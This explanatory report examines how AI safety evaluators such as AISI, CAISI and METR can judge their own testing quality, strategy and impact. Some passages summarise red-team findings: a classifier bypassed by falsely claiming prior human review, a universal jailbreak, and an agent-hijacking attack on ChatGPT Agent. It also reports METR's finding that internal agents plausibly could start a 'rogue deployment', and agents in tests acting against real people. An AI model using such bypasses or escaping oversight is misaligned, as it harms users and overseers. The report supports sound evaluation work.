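# How AI safety evaluation bodies can assess their own process, strategy and assurance quality

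## What evaluation bodies do and what can be assessed about them

An AI safety evaluation body is an organisation outside the developer that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. It may report to the developer, to a government or to the public. Most of the testing is of frontier models, the most capable of their day, and much of it happens before release. The field is young. The American non-profit METR dates from 2022, and the British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

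People who rely on an evaluation body's findings can rarely check them. A minister or journalist cannot rerun a test on an unreleased model. The quality of the body's own work therefore matters, including whether it picked the right risks, measured them correctly and ran the tests as planned, and whether its evidence justifies the confidence readers are likely to take from its report.

### Who does the testing

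Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the Chancellor announced another £120 million for testing and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

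AISI has no regulatory power, as a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 notes, so it needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. According to the same report, AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train their top models, but AISI describes itself as having "privileged access to their development approaches". These accounts are not fully consistent, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is more accurate.

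The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was recently renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assess foreign systems. The mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so the center's success has to be judged by more than one standard.

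By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that their participation is voluntary and that the centre lacks permanent legal standing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

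The United States also has a separate, classified track. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a secret benchmark for cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that when a model crosses the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model's first release to selected partners. This access is also voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

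Unlike the national institutes, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It can request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts these powers with the institutes' more limited mandates.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has no state mandate. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own) are on track to lose control of them. Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free model access. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* put its staff at around 35 and reported that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, could raise funds more easily than hire researchers. In August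 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months.

Commercial testers sell the same kind of service. Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, ran cyber tests on GPT-5 in 2025, and OpenAI summarised them in the model's system card, the developer's description of a model's abilities and risks. In such cases the developer may be paying for a test of its own model. Public money and donations remove that conflict of interest, but an evaluator without legal powers still has another, because it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

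### One test, from the choice of risk to the developer's reply

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute ran tests in its first year. Some details will have changed since, but the order of work is still a good guide. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

An evaluation body first has to decide which models and risks to evaluate. AISI chose models likely to match or exceed the state of the art, using training compute as one indicator, and admitted that this could miss other dangerous systems. It chose risks based on their potential for severe harm, whether a government had special expertise to offer, and whether others were already covering them. Cyber misuse met those criteria and remains one of six risk areas in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*.

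The team then writes a risk model, which describes how something the AI system can do, such as finding software flaws unaided, could lead to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Ideally it also decides in advance which result would count as crossing a danger threshold. All these choices are part of the body's strategy. A body can run excellent tests on the wrong risk, and checking the tests more carefully will not reveal the mistake.

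AISI wanted access to both the version of the model that the public would get and a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator who sees only the public version learns much less about the model's underlying abilities than about its refusals. AISI also wanted to switch safeguards off, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), talk regularly with the developer's engineers, and get guarantees that the developer would not log the test questions. Developers now frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

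The tasks in a cyber test are often "capture the flag" challenges, in which the AI agent must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. A computer can score the result because the agent either finds the flag or does not. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same tasks to humans or to earlier models to get a baseline, without which a success rate of 40 per cent, for example, would be hard to interpret. Before the new model arrived, staff also wrote and reviewed the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, including the kinds of headline claim it might make. AISI likened this to preregistration, the scientific practice of committing to a plan before seeing the data. It also prepared early because time before a release is short and quality checks suffer under pressure.

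How deep the test goes depends on what turns up. AISI's pilot scheme had three tiers:

- Light: automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard: one to two weeks of manual work, including some expert attacks on the model, if the light tests suggest a relevant jump in capability.
- Elevated: several weeks of full expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps human volunteers, if the standard tests raise concern or the jump is large.

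The scheme saves effort, but whether deeper tests are run depends on the results of the lightest ones. If a light test misses a dangerous ability, evaluators may never run the deeper tests that might have found it. AISI listed the reliability of these first tests as an open scientific question.

Then the evaluators try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They vary the prompts and settings, fine-tune the model, circumvent its safeguards, and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or lets it retry. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could. Elicitation can also overestimate what the model can do if the team tunes its methods on the same tasks it later scores, so AISI kept separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

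Free-text answers are hard to score, unlike captured flags. To mark written answers, AISI used a second language model with a rubric from subject experts, and calibrated its marks against those of human experts. AISI also favoured partial credit, which can show how close a model is to a threshold it has not yet crossed.

Test design, elicitation and scoring together make up the measurement. Its most important properties are validity, which is whether the test measures what the evaluators say it does in their report, and reliability, which is whether repeating the test under the same conditions would give about the same result.

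Even when tests are well designed, staff may skip a planned step, misconfigure the test environment or leak sensitive material. A reviewer can examine the conduct of the tests by comparing the plan with the logs. Conduct includes security. AISI gave each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name and allowed only named staff to have access. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed no sensitive information was lost.

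Finally, the body reports its findings and the developer responds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express. Much of its other work is shared only with certain agencies and the companies. The same article reports that AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said of the companies that receive such findings, "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

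The assurance quality of an evaluation report is how well the evaluator's access, evidence, competence and independence support the confidence the report encourages readers to have. What readers can justifiably conclude from the report depends on this quality. In its first year, AISI judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for its tests to certify a system as safe.

A review that METR published on 5 November 2026 is harder to assess. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam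 McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the cuts by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. METR's estimate may be sound, but readers have to take more of it on trust than if they could see the evidence, and better measurement by METR would not change that.

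### Output, outcome and impact

Even good tests may change nothing, so evaluators of public programmes distinguish between what an organisation produces (its output), what others do differently because of it (the outcome) and the resulting change in harm or risk (the impact). AISI's published findings on Mythos are an output. If OpenAI strengthens a safeguard because Davies's team broke it, that is an outcome. The impact would be the cyberattacks that the stronger safeguard stops or deters.

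Outputs are the easiest to count, and evaluation bodies mostly report them. CAISI's count of 40 evaluations is one example. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, leads with a Frontier Risk Report based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This finding is an output, which would lead to an outcome if, for example, a company tightened its monitoring in response.

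The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists three ways it hopes to have an impact: informing governments so that they can make well-targeted policy, turning research into shared standards and protocols, and helping developers make specific safety improvements. This list could be developed into a theory of change, a written chain of steps from activities to effects. It does not yet show that any step happened because of AISI. For example, a developer might have found and fixed a weakness that AISI reported without AISI's help. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the body had not acted, is usually the hardest part to establish.

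Budgets and staff numbers are inputs to all of this. The extra £120 million for AISI shows that ministers value the institute, but it is weak evidence about whether the institute has reduced any risk.

### Meta-evaluation and its standards

Programme evaluation is the discipline that judges whether schools, health schemes and social programmes work. Michael Scriven, a philosopher and one of its founders, introduced the term "meta-evaluation" in 1969 for the evaluation of evaluations. He later called it an ethical as well as a scientific obligation wherever other people's welfare is at stake.

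Daniel Stufflebeam, an American evaluation researcher, developed a procedure for meta-evaluation, with criteria and checklists. He distinguished formative meta-evaluation, which helps evaluators improve a study while planning or running it, from summative meta-evaluation, which judges the finished study. The formative kind probably matters more for AI testing. A verdict on a finished test comes too late for the model tested, but a flaw in the method can carry over into the next test.

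Stufflebeam was also the first chair of the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation, a coalition of American professional associations that issued its first standards in 1981. The third edition of its *Program Evaluation Standards*, from 2011, has 30 standards under five headings. The committee had educational programmes in mind, so applying the headings to an AI evaluation body takes some translation:

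| Heading | Concern | A question for an AI evaluation body |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Whether the findings serve the people who need them | Did the developer or the government get the result early enough to change a decision? |
| Feasibility | Whether the work is practical with the means available | Can this team do this test properly in the weeks before release? |
| Propriety | Whether the work is legal, fair and free of undisclosed conflicts | Who pays, who supplies the model, and can either of them alter the report? |
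| Accuracy | Whether the conclusions are sound | If the report concludes that a model cannot do something, how hard did the evaluators try to make it? |
| Accountability | Whether the evaluators document their work and open it to review | Could a qualified outsider follow the records and reach the same conclusion? |

The headings can conflict. Quick publication on Mythos was good for utility, but speed can leave less time for the checks that accuracy needs. In METR's review, keeping a confidentiality agreement was a matter of propriety, but it reduced accountability. The standards contain no formula for these trade-offs, so a reviewer has to judge them case by case and state which heading was compromised.

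The accountability heading covers internal and external meta-evaluation, which in practice take three forms: self-assessment, internal review and external review. In self-assessment, the team that did the work examines it. The team knows every shortcut it took but is the least likely to question its own assumptions. Internal review brings in colleagues from outside the team. At the AI Security Institute, research directors and external advisers commented on plans and draft reports before testing began. Colleagues can catch errors that the team missed, although they share its employer and its interest in a good reputation.

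In external review, such as peer review or accreditation, people outside the body assess it. This works only if they can see both the evidence and the criteria. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so the public could not check the testing against it. For the classified cyber benchmark, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal to use federally funded research centres as outside assessors, partly because they already have the necessary secure facilities.

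Reviewers also need to be independent of the evaluator, but the field is so small that few are. AISI would be an obvious candidate to review METR's technical work, but METR lists AISI as both a partner and a funder.

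## Can the tested systems' results show whether the evaluator succeeds?

Independent reviewers are scarce, but every evaluation body already has a record of what its tests found. The number of flaws in that record depends on the systems as well as on the tester, so a poor evaluator can report as many as an excellent one. British ministers defend AISI roughly on the grounds that it keeps finding flaws and developers keep fixing them. They have some good evidence, but the number of flaws found can't by itself show that AISI does its job well.

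### The case for judging by findings

According to *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI attacks developers' safeguards partly to help them make their systems more secure. If AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, the fix is direct evidence that AISI is helping developers.

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August of that year. AISI had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, and the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. AISI would find a way through, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and AISI would attack again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product,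 and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the classifiers that flag harmful content.

CAISI contributed fewer findings, but they were more striking. Its team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. At first the team thought attackers could not use them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

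Anthropic published a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers found they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack instead of blocking only the one the testers had built.

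These are outcomes in the sense used earlier, because the companies changed their products. The accounts are more credible because publishing them meant admitting weaknesses, although both companies benefit from being seen to cooperate with governments.

### What the government counts

Ministers make the same case with less detail. In *Artificial Intelligence*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 27 March that AISI's testing had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. On 28 April Narayan said AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". On 10 June Narayan credited AISI's largest study of AI agents with "identifying tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in sectors including finance and healthcare.

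AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes more cautious claims in its annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). It states that AISI "has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models", lists the publication of AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report as a key achievement and records £240 million of continued investment in the institute. The performance report contains no count of vulnerabilities. AISI's work falls under the outcome "technology you can trust", and its only indicator is the share of British adults who say they encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period. That share was 66 per cent in mid-2025, and AISI could do excellent work for years without changing it.

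The vulnerability figures come from AISI. Its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", and that a study of AI agents with the security company Grey Swan had identified 62,000. These figures don't show the relative value of the two projects, and they almost certainly count different things. A tester who counts every successful attack will get a far larger number than one who counts distinct weaknesses, and neither number measures severity. For example, the universal jailbreak that made Anthropic restructure its safeguards would count as only one distinct weakness.

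### Two bodies with the same count

Suppose everyone agreed on a unit, and evaluation bodies reported how many systems had a given type of flaw. A body tests N systems, and a share p of them has the flaw. The test detects a share s of the flawed systems (its sensitivity) and wrongly reports a share f of the sound ones as flawed (its false-alarm rate).

There are Np flawed systems, and on average the body reports Nps of them. There are N(1 − p) sound systems, and on average it wrongly reports N(1 − p)f of those. The expected number of reports is the sum:

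N[ps + (1 − p)f]

The table applies this to three invented bodies, each of which tests 20 systems.

| | Body A | Body B | Body C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems with the flaw (p) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Systems with the flaw | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Systems reported as flawed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct reports | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Flawed systems missed | 8 | 0 | 0 |
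| Flawed systems among the 12 passed | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three bodies reports eight flawed systems. Body B finds every flawed system and makes no false reports. Body A misses as many flawed systems as it finds, and two thirds of the systems it passes are flawed, so a minister who relied on one of its passes would usually be wrong. Body C misses no flawed systems, but half of its reports are false, so developers will waste time on them.

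An outsider sees only the number of systems tested (N) and the number of reports, which is not enough to determine the share of systems that are flawed (p), the evaluator's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Even if the outsider knows that there are no false alarms, eight reports from 20 systems are compatible with any value of p from 0.4 to 1, and each value implies a different sensitivity. The count becomes informative only if someone measures sensitivity separately, for example by planting known flaws.

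Tracking the count over time does not show whether an evaluator is succeeding. Suppose Body A's reports fall from eight to four. Developers may have learned from its work and halved the share of flawed systems, which would be a success. Or its tests may have fallen behind newer systems, halving its sensitivity. Either change would produce an expected count of four.

Luck also affects the count, because the formula gives only an average. If Body A has an even chance of catching each of its 16 flawed systems, independently of the others, it will report between six and ten of them about four times in five. Raising its sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.6 would be a real improvement, but it would raise the expected count only from 8 to 9.6, and chance could easily hide that difference in a single round of tests.

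MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that every model AISI had tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. If every system has the flaw and AISI finds it every time, then AISI's sensitivity is 1 for the crude question of whether a model can be jailbroken at all. That is an achievement, but the proportion of models jailbroken can't go any higher, so it can no longer show whether AISI's work is improving. It also doesn't show how many other jailbreaks AISI missed in the same models.

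AISI measures how much effort a break-in takes, which is more useful in this situation. MLex reports that break-ins came to take AISI's testers 40 times longer than before. Safeguards have therefore probably become stronger, unless the testers have become much worse or lost access that used to help them. Even so, the figure is better evidence about the safeguards than about AISI.

### Who gets the credit for a fix

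Some of the flaws that AISI reported would probably have been found without it, because developers run their own tests and also hire other outsiders. OpenAI's 2025 work with AISI was part of a larger effort in which OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws through bug bounties, which it says bring in a large and varied supply of reports.

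The evaluator's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose it reports 12 flaws and the developer fixes them all, but would have found nine of them before release without help. The evaluator can truthfully claim 12 fixes, but it kept only three flaws from reaching the public. If it found the other nine earlier than the developer would have, it also saved some time.

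CAISI probably deserves more credit for its two ChatGPT Agent findings than it would get from a simple count. The attack required expertise in both conventional security and AI agents, and OpenAI had already released the product without finding it. AISI deserves less credit for some of its findings because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts and shared information that a real attacker would not have. OpenAI acknowledged that this allowed AISI to find some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find. Fixing those failures is still worthwhile, but it probably prevents less harm than fixing a flaw that any user could find by accident.

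The count can also understate an evaluator's effect. A developer that expects AISI to attack its safeguards has a reason to test them harder first. If it finds and fixes ten flaws before AISI starts testing, the prospect of AISI's tests may have prompted the fixes, but AISI's total won't include them. Establishing why the developer made them takes evidence from inside the developer.

### What the body tests, and how hard

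An evaluation body partly controls p, because it chooses which systems to test. AISI selects the models likely to be most capable. Another body might select systems from small developers with few safeguards, and it would probably find more flaws per system. Neither body's results would represent AI systems in general, and differences between their counts would mainly reflect which systems they chose.

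Sometimes others decide which systems an evaluator can test. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the companies' newest systems. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until the American government had tested them. AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By mid-October, Narayan had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI's findings had dropped in September, the explanation would have been diplomatic, not a decline in its testers' skill.

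The difficulty of the test matters just as much, as AISI's results from December 2026 illustrate. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). An AI agent had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, and the designers had planted no route for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three models might have succeeded on an easier range or failed on a harder one, so the gap between their results depends on how difficult AISI made the range.

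Details of the set-up pushed the scores in both directions:

- A misconfigured router let the model fake connections from inside the network. It could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, as AISI had intended it to do.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well inside the simulation, and no human defenders were watching the network.
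- Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could have made the attacks more successful.

AISI regarded the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of what the models can do with more help, but the simulated conditions may have made them look more capable than they would be against a real, defended company. British officials who used AI to look for flaws in government software similarly wrote in *When AI leaves the lab* that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

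Test conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the models. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around 1 October, including tighter control of internet access. Agents had internet access in earlier tests because real attackers would have it. If they now have less, the same model may score lower than it would have before the pause, so scores from the two periods should not be compared directly.

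A high score on a dangerous task is bad news about the model but weak evidence about how well the evaluator works. If AISI finds that a model can take over a network, how well AISI has done depends on whether the finding is true or an artefact of the router. The same applies when a model scores zero.

### Harm that does not happen

Evaluators look for flaws to prevent harm, but prevented harm leaves no record. Suppose an evaluator's work leads developers to fix eight flaws, each of which had an independent 2 per cent chance of allowing a serious attack within the year. Even with none of them fixed, the probability of a year without such an attack would have been 0.98 to the power of eight, or about 85 per cent. We should therefore expect a year without an attack whether or not the evaluator was useful. Seeing the difference would take many years, or many comparable systems without an evaluator.

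A government programme that uses AI models to scan official software has the same difficulty. It is separate from AISI's testing of models, although AISI specialists helped. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credited two pilots with helping to identify and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. By December the total had passed 1,300 across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Around the same time, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported that a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had left millions of benefit claimants unable to use many of its online services. The attack does not prove that the programme failed, because there might have been more such attacks without the 1,300 findings, or the same number.

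### When the count becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities start using it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the wider point that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target, because those judged by it find ways to improve the number without improving what it was supposed to measure.

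An evaluation body under pressure to report more flaws could easily do so by testing weaker systems, splitting one weakness into several reports, or lowering its standard of proof. These changes would raise N, p or f in the formula without changing s. For example, a body with a sensitivity of 0.5 that tests 20 systems, 40 per cent of them flawed, finds four flawed systems and misses four. If it switches to 20 systems of which 80 per cent are flawed, it finds eight and misses eight, which doubles its headline figure even though its tests are no better.

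Evaluators would be most tempted to abandon slow investigations. CAISI's team, for example, could have set aside its two ChatGPT Agent flaws when they looked useless and moved on to easier ones. A target of "flaws fixed" would instead tempt evaluators to neglect the deepest problems, because developers often cannot fix those quickly.

There is no public evidence that AISI has such a target or has distorted its work in this way. The danger is a prediction from how people respond to targets elsewhere. But ministers have already shown a preference for large totals, which are easily inflated even when nobody intends it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* describes an earlier stage of the software-scanning programme, in which participants made 407 findings in the code of nine departments. Some were serious and previously unknown, but the total also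 included flaws that the departments already knew about and had mitigated by other means.

### Flaws found after a clean report

Results are much more informative when compared with the evaluator's earlier claims. If a body reports that a safeguard resisted a certain type of attack, and an outside researcher then breaks the safeguard with such an attack, the body has missed something.

Such misses put an upper limit on sensitivity. Suppose a body correctly reported eight of 20 systems as flawed and passed the other 12, and researchers later show that three of the 12 had the same flaw at the time of the test. The body caught eight of at least 11 flawed systems, so its sensitivity was at most 73 per cent, and lower if there were misses that researchers did not find. An absence of reported misses is not evidence of good performance if nobody has looked for them.

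Before blaming the evaluator for missing a flaw, a reviewer has to check that the flaw was in the version tested. Developers often change a model or its safeguards between the test and the release. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI gave AISI an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra than the one it released, and that OpenAI said the released version had stricter cyber safeguards. The reviewer also has to check that the flaw was within what the evaluator claimed to have tested, and that the evaluator had enough access to find it.

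Those conditions rule out some apparent misses by evaluators. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak led the American government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. That would count as a miss for an evaluation body only if the body had tested the relevant safeguard and found no way round it. The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are a clearer example of a miss, but it was OpenAI that missed them. CAISI had used its early access mainly to understand how the product worked and found the flaws after release, so it had not previously reported finding none.

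Evaluators can make themselves easier to check by writing narrow claims, such as "Two experts spent 80 hours trying to build a universal jailbreak for this version and failed." Later events can cast doubt on that claim, whereas "We found no serious problems" is nearly impossible to refute. The narrow claim is more useful to the reader for the same reason.

### Retests and forecasts

If AISI's attack worked before a fix and fails afterwards, and nothing else has changed, a retest shows that the fix works against that attack. Close variants are also worth testing, because a developer can block the exact attack and leave the weakness in place. In its work with OpenAI, AISI also kept looking for new universal attacks, and towards the end it needed sophisticated techniques to find them. Developing an attack also set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned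 a real attacker. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

This is better evidence than the dozen or so reports from the same work because it shows a change in the product. But the same AISI team did the testing before and after, so if it overlooked a whole category of attack in May, it probably overlooked it in August too. A retest by a different team would be stronger evidence.

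Forecasts give the evaluator less room to choose how it is judged. AISI estimates how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to double. IT Pro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI put this doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged to Parliament in September that the most recent models were well ahead of the published trend.

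AISI also misjudged how long the Zero Energy range would last. It had planned to use the range for several months, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the tests to last much longer, TRT Haber reports. But The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that a model solved the range "the first time we used it".

All of these errors underestimate progress. They may share one cause, a real acceleration in 2026 that surprised many people, so they are weaker evidence than several independent mistakes would be. AISI said it was unclear whether the new models represented a faster trend. Still, a body that repeatedly underestimates progress will build tests that go out of date too soon, which matters when it plans its next five-month project. The errors do not show that AISI's measurements are wrong, and AISI itself found them through its own testing and published the results.

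To learn more from forecasts, an evaluation body would have to record them in advance, each with a range of outcomes and a probability. It could score a forecast such as "We are 80 per cent confident that no model will solve this range before June", and after a few dozen it would know whether forecasts made with 80 per cent confidence come true about 80 per cent of the time. A trend line without a range of outcomes lets people decide afterwards how large a miss was.

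### How far results can settle the matter

Test results are better at exposing a poor evaluator than at confirming a good one. Discovering a flaw that the body said was absent can prove that a test failed, and repeated bad forecasts can reveal a bias. But finding many flaws does not prove that the body missed few, and fixes do not prove that developers needed its help. Findings also show almost nothing about how well AISI serves its other purpose, informing governments, because an accurate test that finds nothing wrong can be exactly what a minister needs.

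A published count of flaws would be more useful if the evaluator also reported how many systems it tested and how it chose them, how much time and access its testers had, how many of the flaws were serious and new to the developer, and which of its earlier clean reports later proved wrong. The evaluator already has most of this information or could ask the developer for it. The list of mistaken clean reports would be the most uncomfortable to publish, but it would most help readers judge the next clean report.

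## Assessing strategic goals and impact

An evaluation body could publish all its findings, including its mistakes, and still have spent the year on the wrong risks or reported to people who ignored its work. To judge its strategy, a reviewer has to know what the body wants to achieve and how it expects its tests to help.

AISI aims to inform governments so that they can keep the public safe. Several steps lie between its tests and a safer public, and other people must take most of them. A theory of change sets out these steps so that a reviewer can check each one separately.

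### A theory of change, link by link

For a body that tests models before release, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Assumption | Indicator | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right risk chosen | The body tests for the most severe harms, and nobody else covers them as well | Share of the year's serious AI incidents that fall within its test areas | Serious incidents keep coming from areas it never considered |
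| Access obtained | Developers share the models that matter, and no government stops them | Share of major models tested before release, and days of access to each | Developers refuse, delay or supply a different version from the one they release |
| Flaw found in time | The tests can expose the flaw in the days available | Days between the finding and the release | Results arrive after release, or outsiders soon find what the body missed |
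| Finding believed | The recipient understands the evidence and trusts it | Share of findings that recipients accept or reproduce | Recipients dispute the results or ask someone else to repeat the test |
| Decision changed | Someone with the power to act does so, and would not have done so otherwise | Fixes, delays or policies whose internal records cite the finding | The release goes ahead unchanged, or the developer had already planned the fix |
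| Risk reduced | The change makes harm less likely | Retests, including close variants of the attack | The flaw reopens, or attackers switch to another route |

If each of the six links holds 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8^6). Improving a link that is already strong adds little. Suppose five links hold 90 per cent of the time, but developers and ministers act on only 30 per cent of the findings they believe. The chain then holds 18 per cent of the time. Perfecting the body's tests, so that they always found the flaw in time, would raise that to 20 per cent, while persuading people to act on half of the findings they believe would raise it to 30 per cent. A body staffed mainly by researchers may still prefer to work on its tests.

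A finding can have an impact in different ways, depending on who believes it. A developer can fix the flaw or delay the release. A minister can warn hospitals, pay for better defences or propose a law.

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, recommends that evaluators also explore the "negative programme theory", meaning all the reasons why the steps might not happen. For example, a developer might block only the exact attack AISI used, or cut its own safety testing because it expects AISI to catch any problems. The guidance advises building the theory with the people involved and revising it as evidence comes in. For AISI, that would mean asking the engineers and officials who receive its reports, since they know which ones came too late.

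Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception and dangerous capabilities, published an early theory of change for this field, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). It describes several ways testing could improve safety. Most directly, an auditor identifies a dangerous system and the developer does not release it. Testing could also give researchers several attempts at making a system safe, because they would learn of a failure before it did damage. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might persuade policymakers to regulate, and developers who expected an audit might take more care.

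Apollo was unusually open about how audits could make things worse, by creating false confidence or giving developers an excuse to neglect their own safety work. It also listed the assumptions its theory depended on, including that the law would require independent audits and that a worrying result would trigger specific action. Apollo wrote that there was "not much point in doing audits" if they did not lead to interventions that improved safety.

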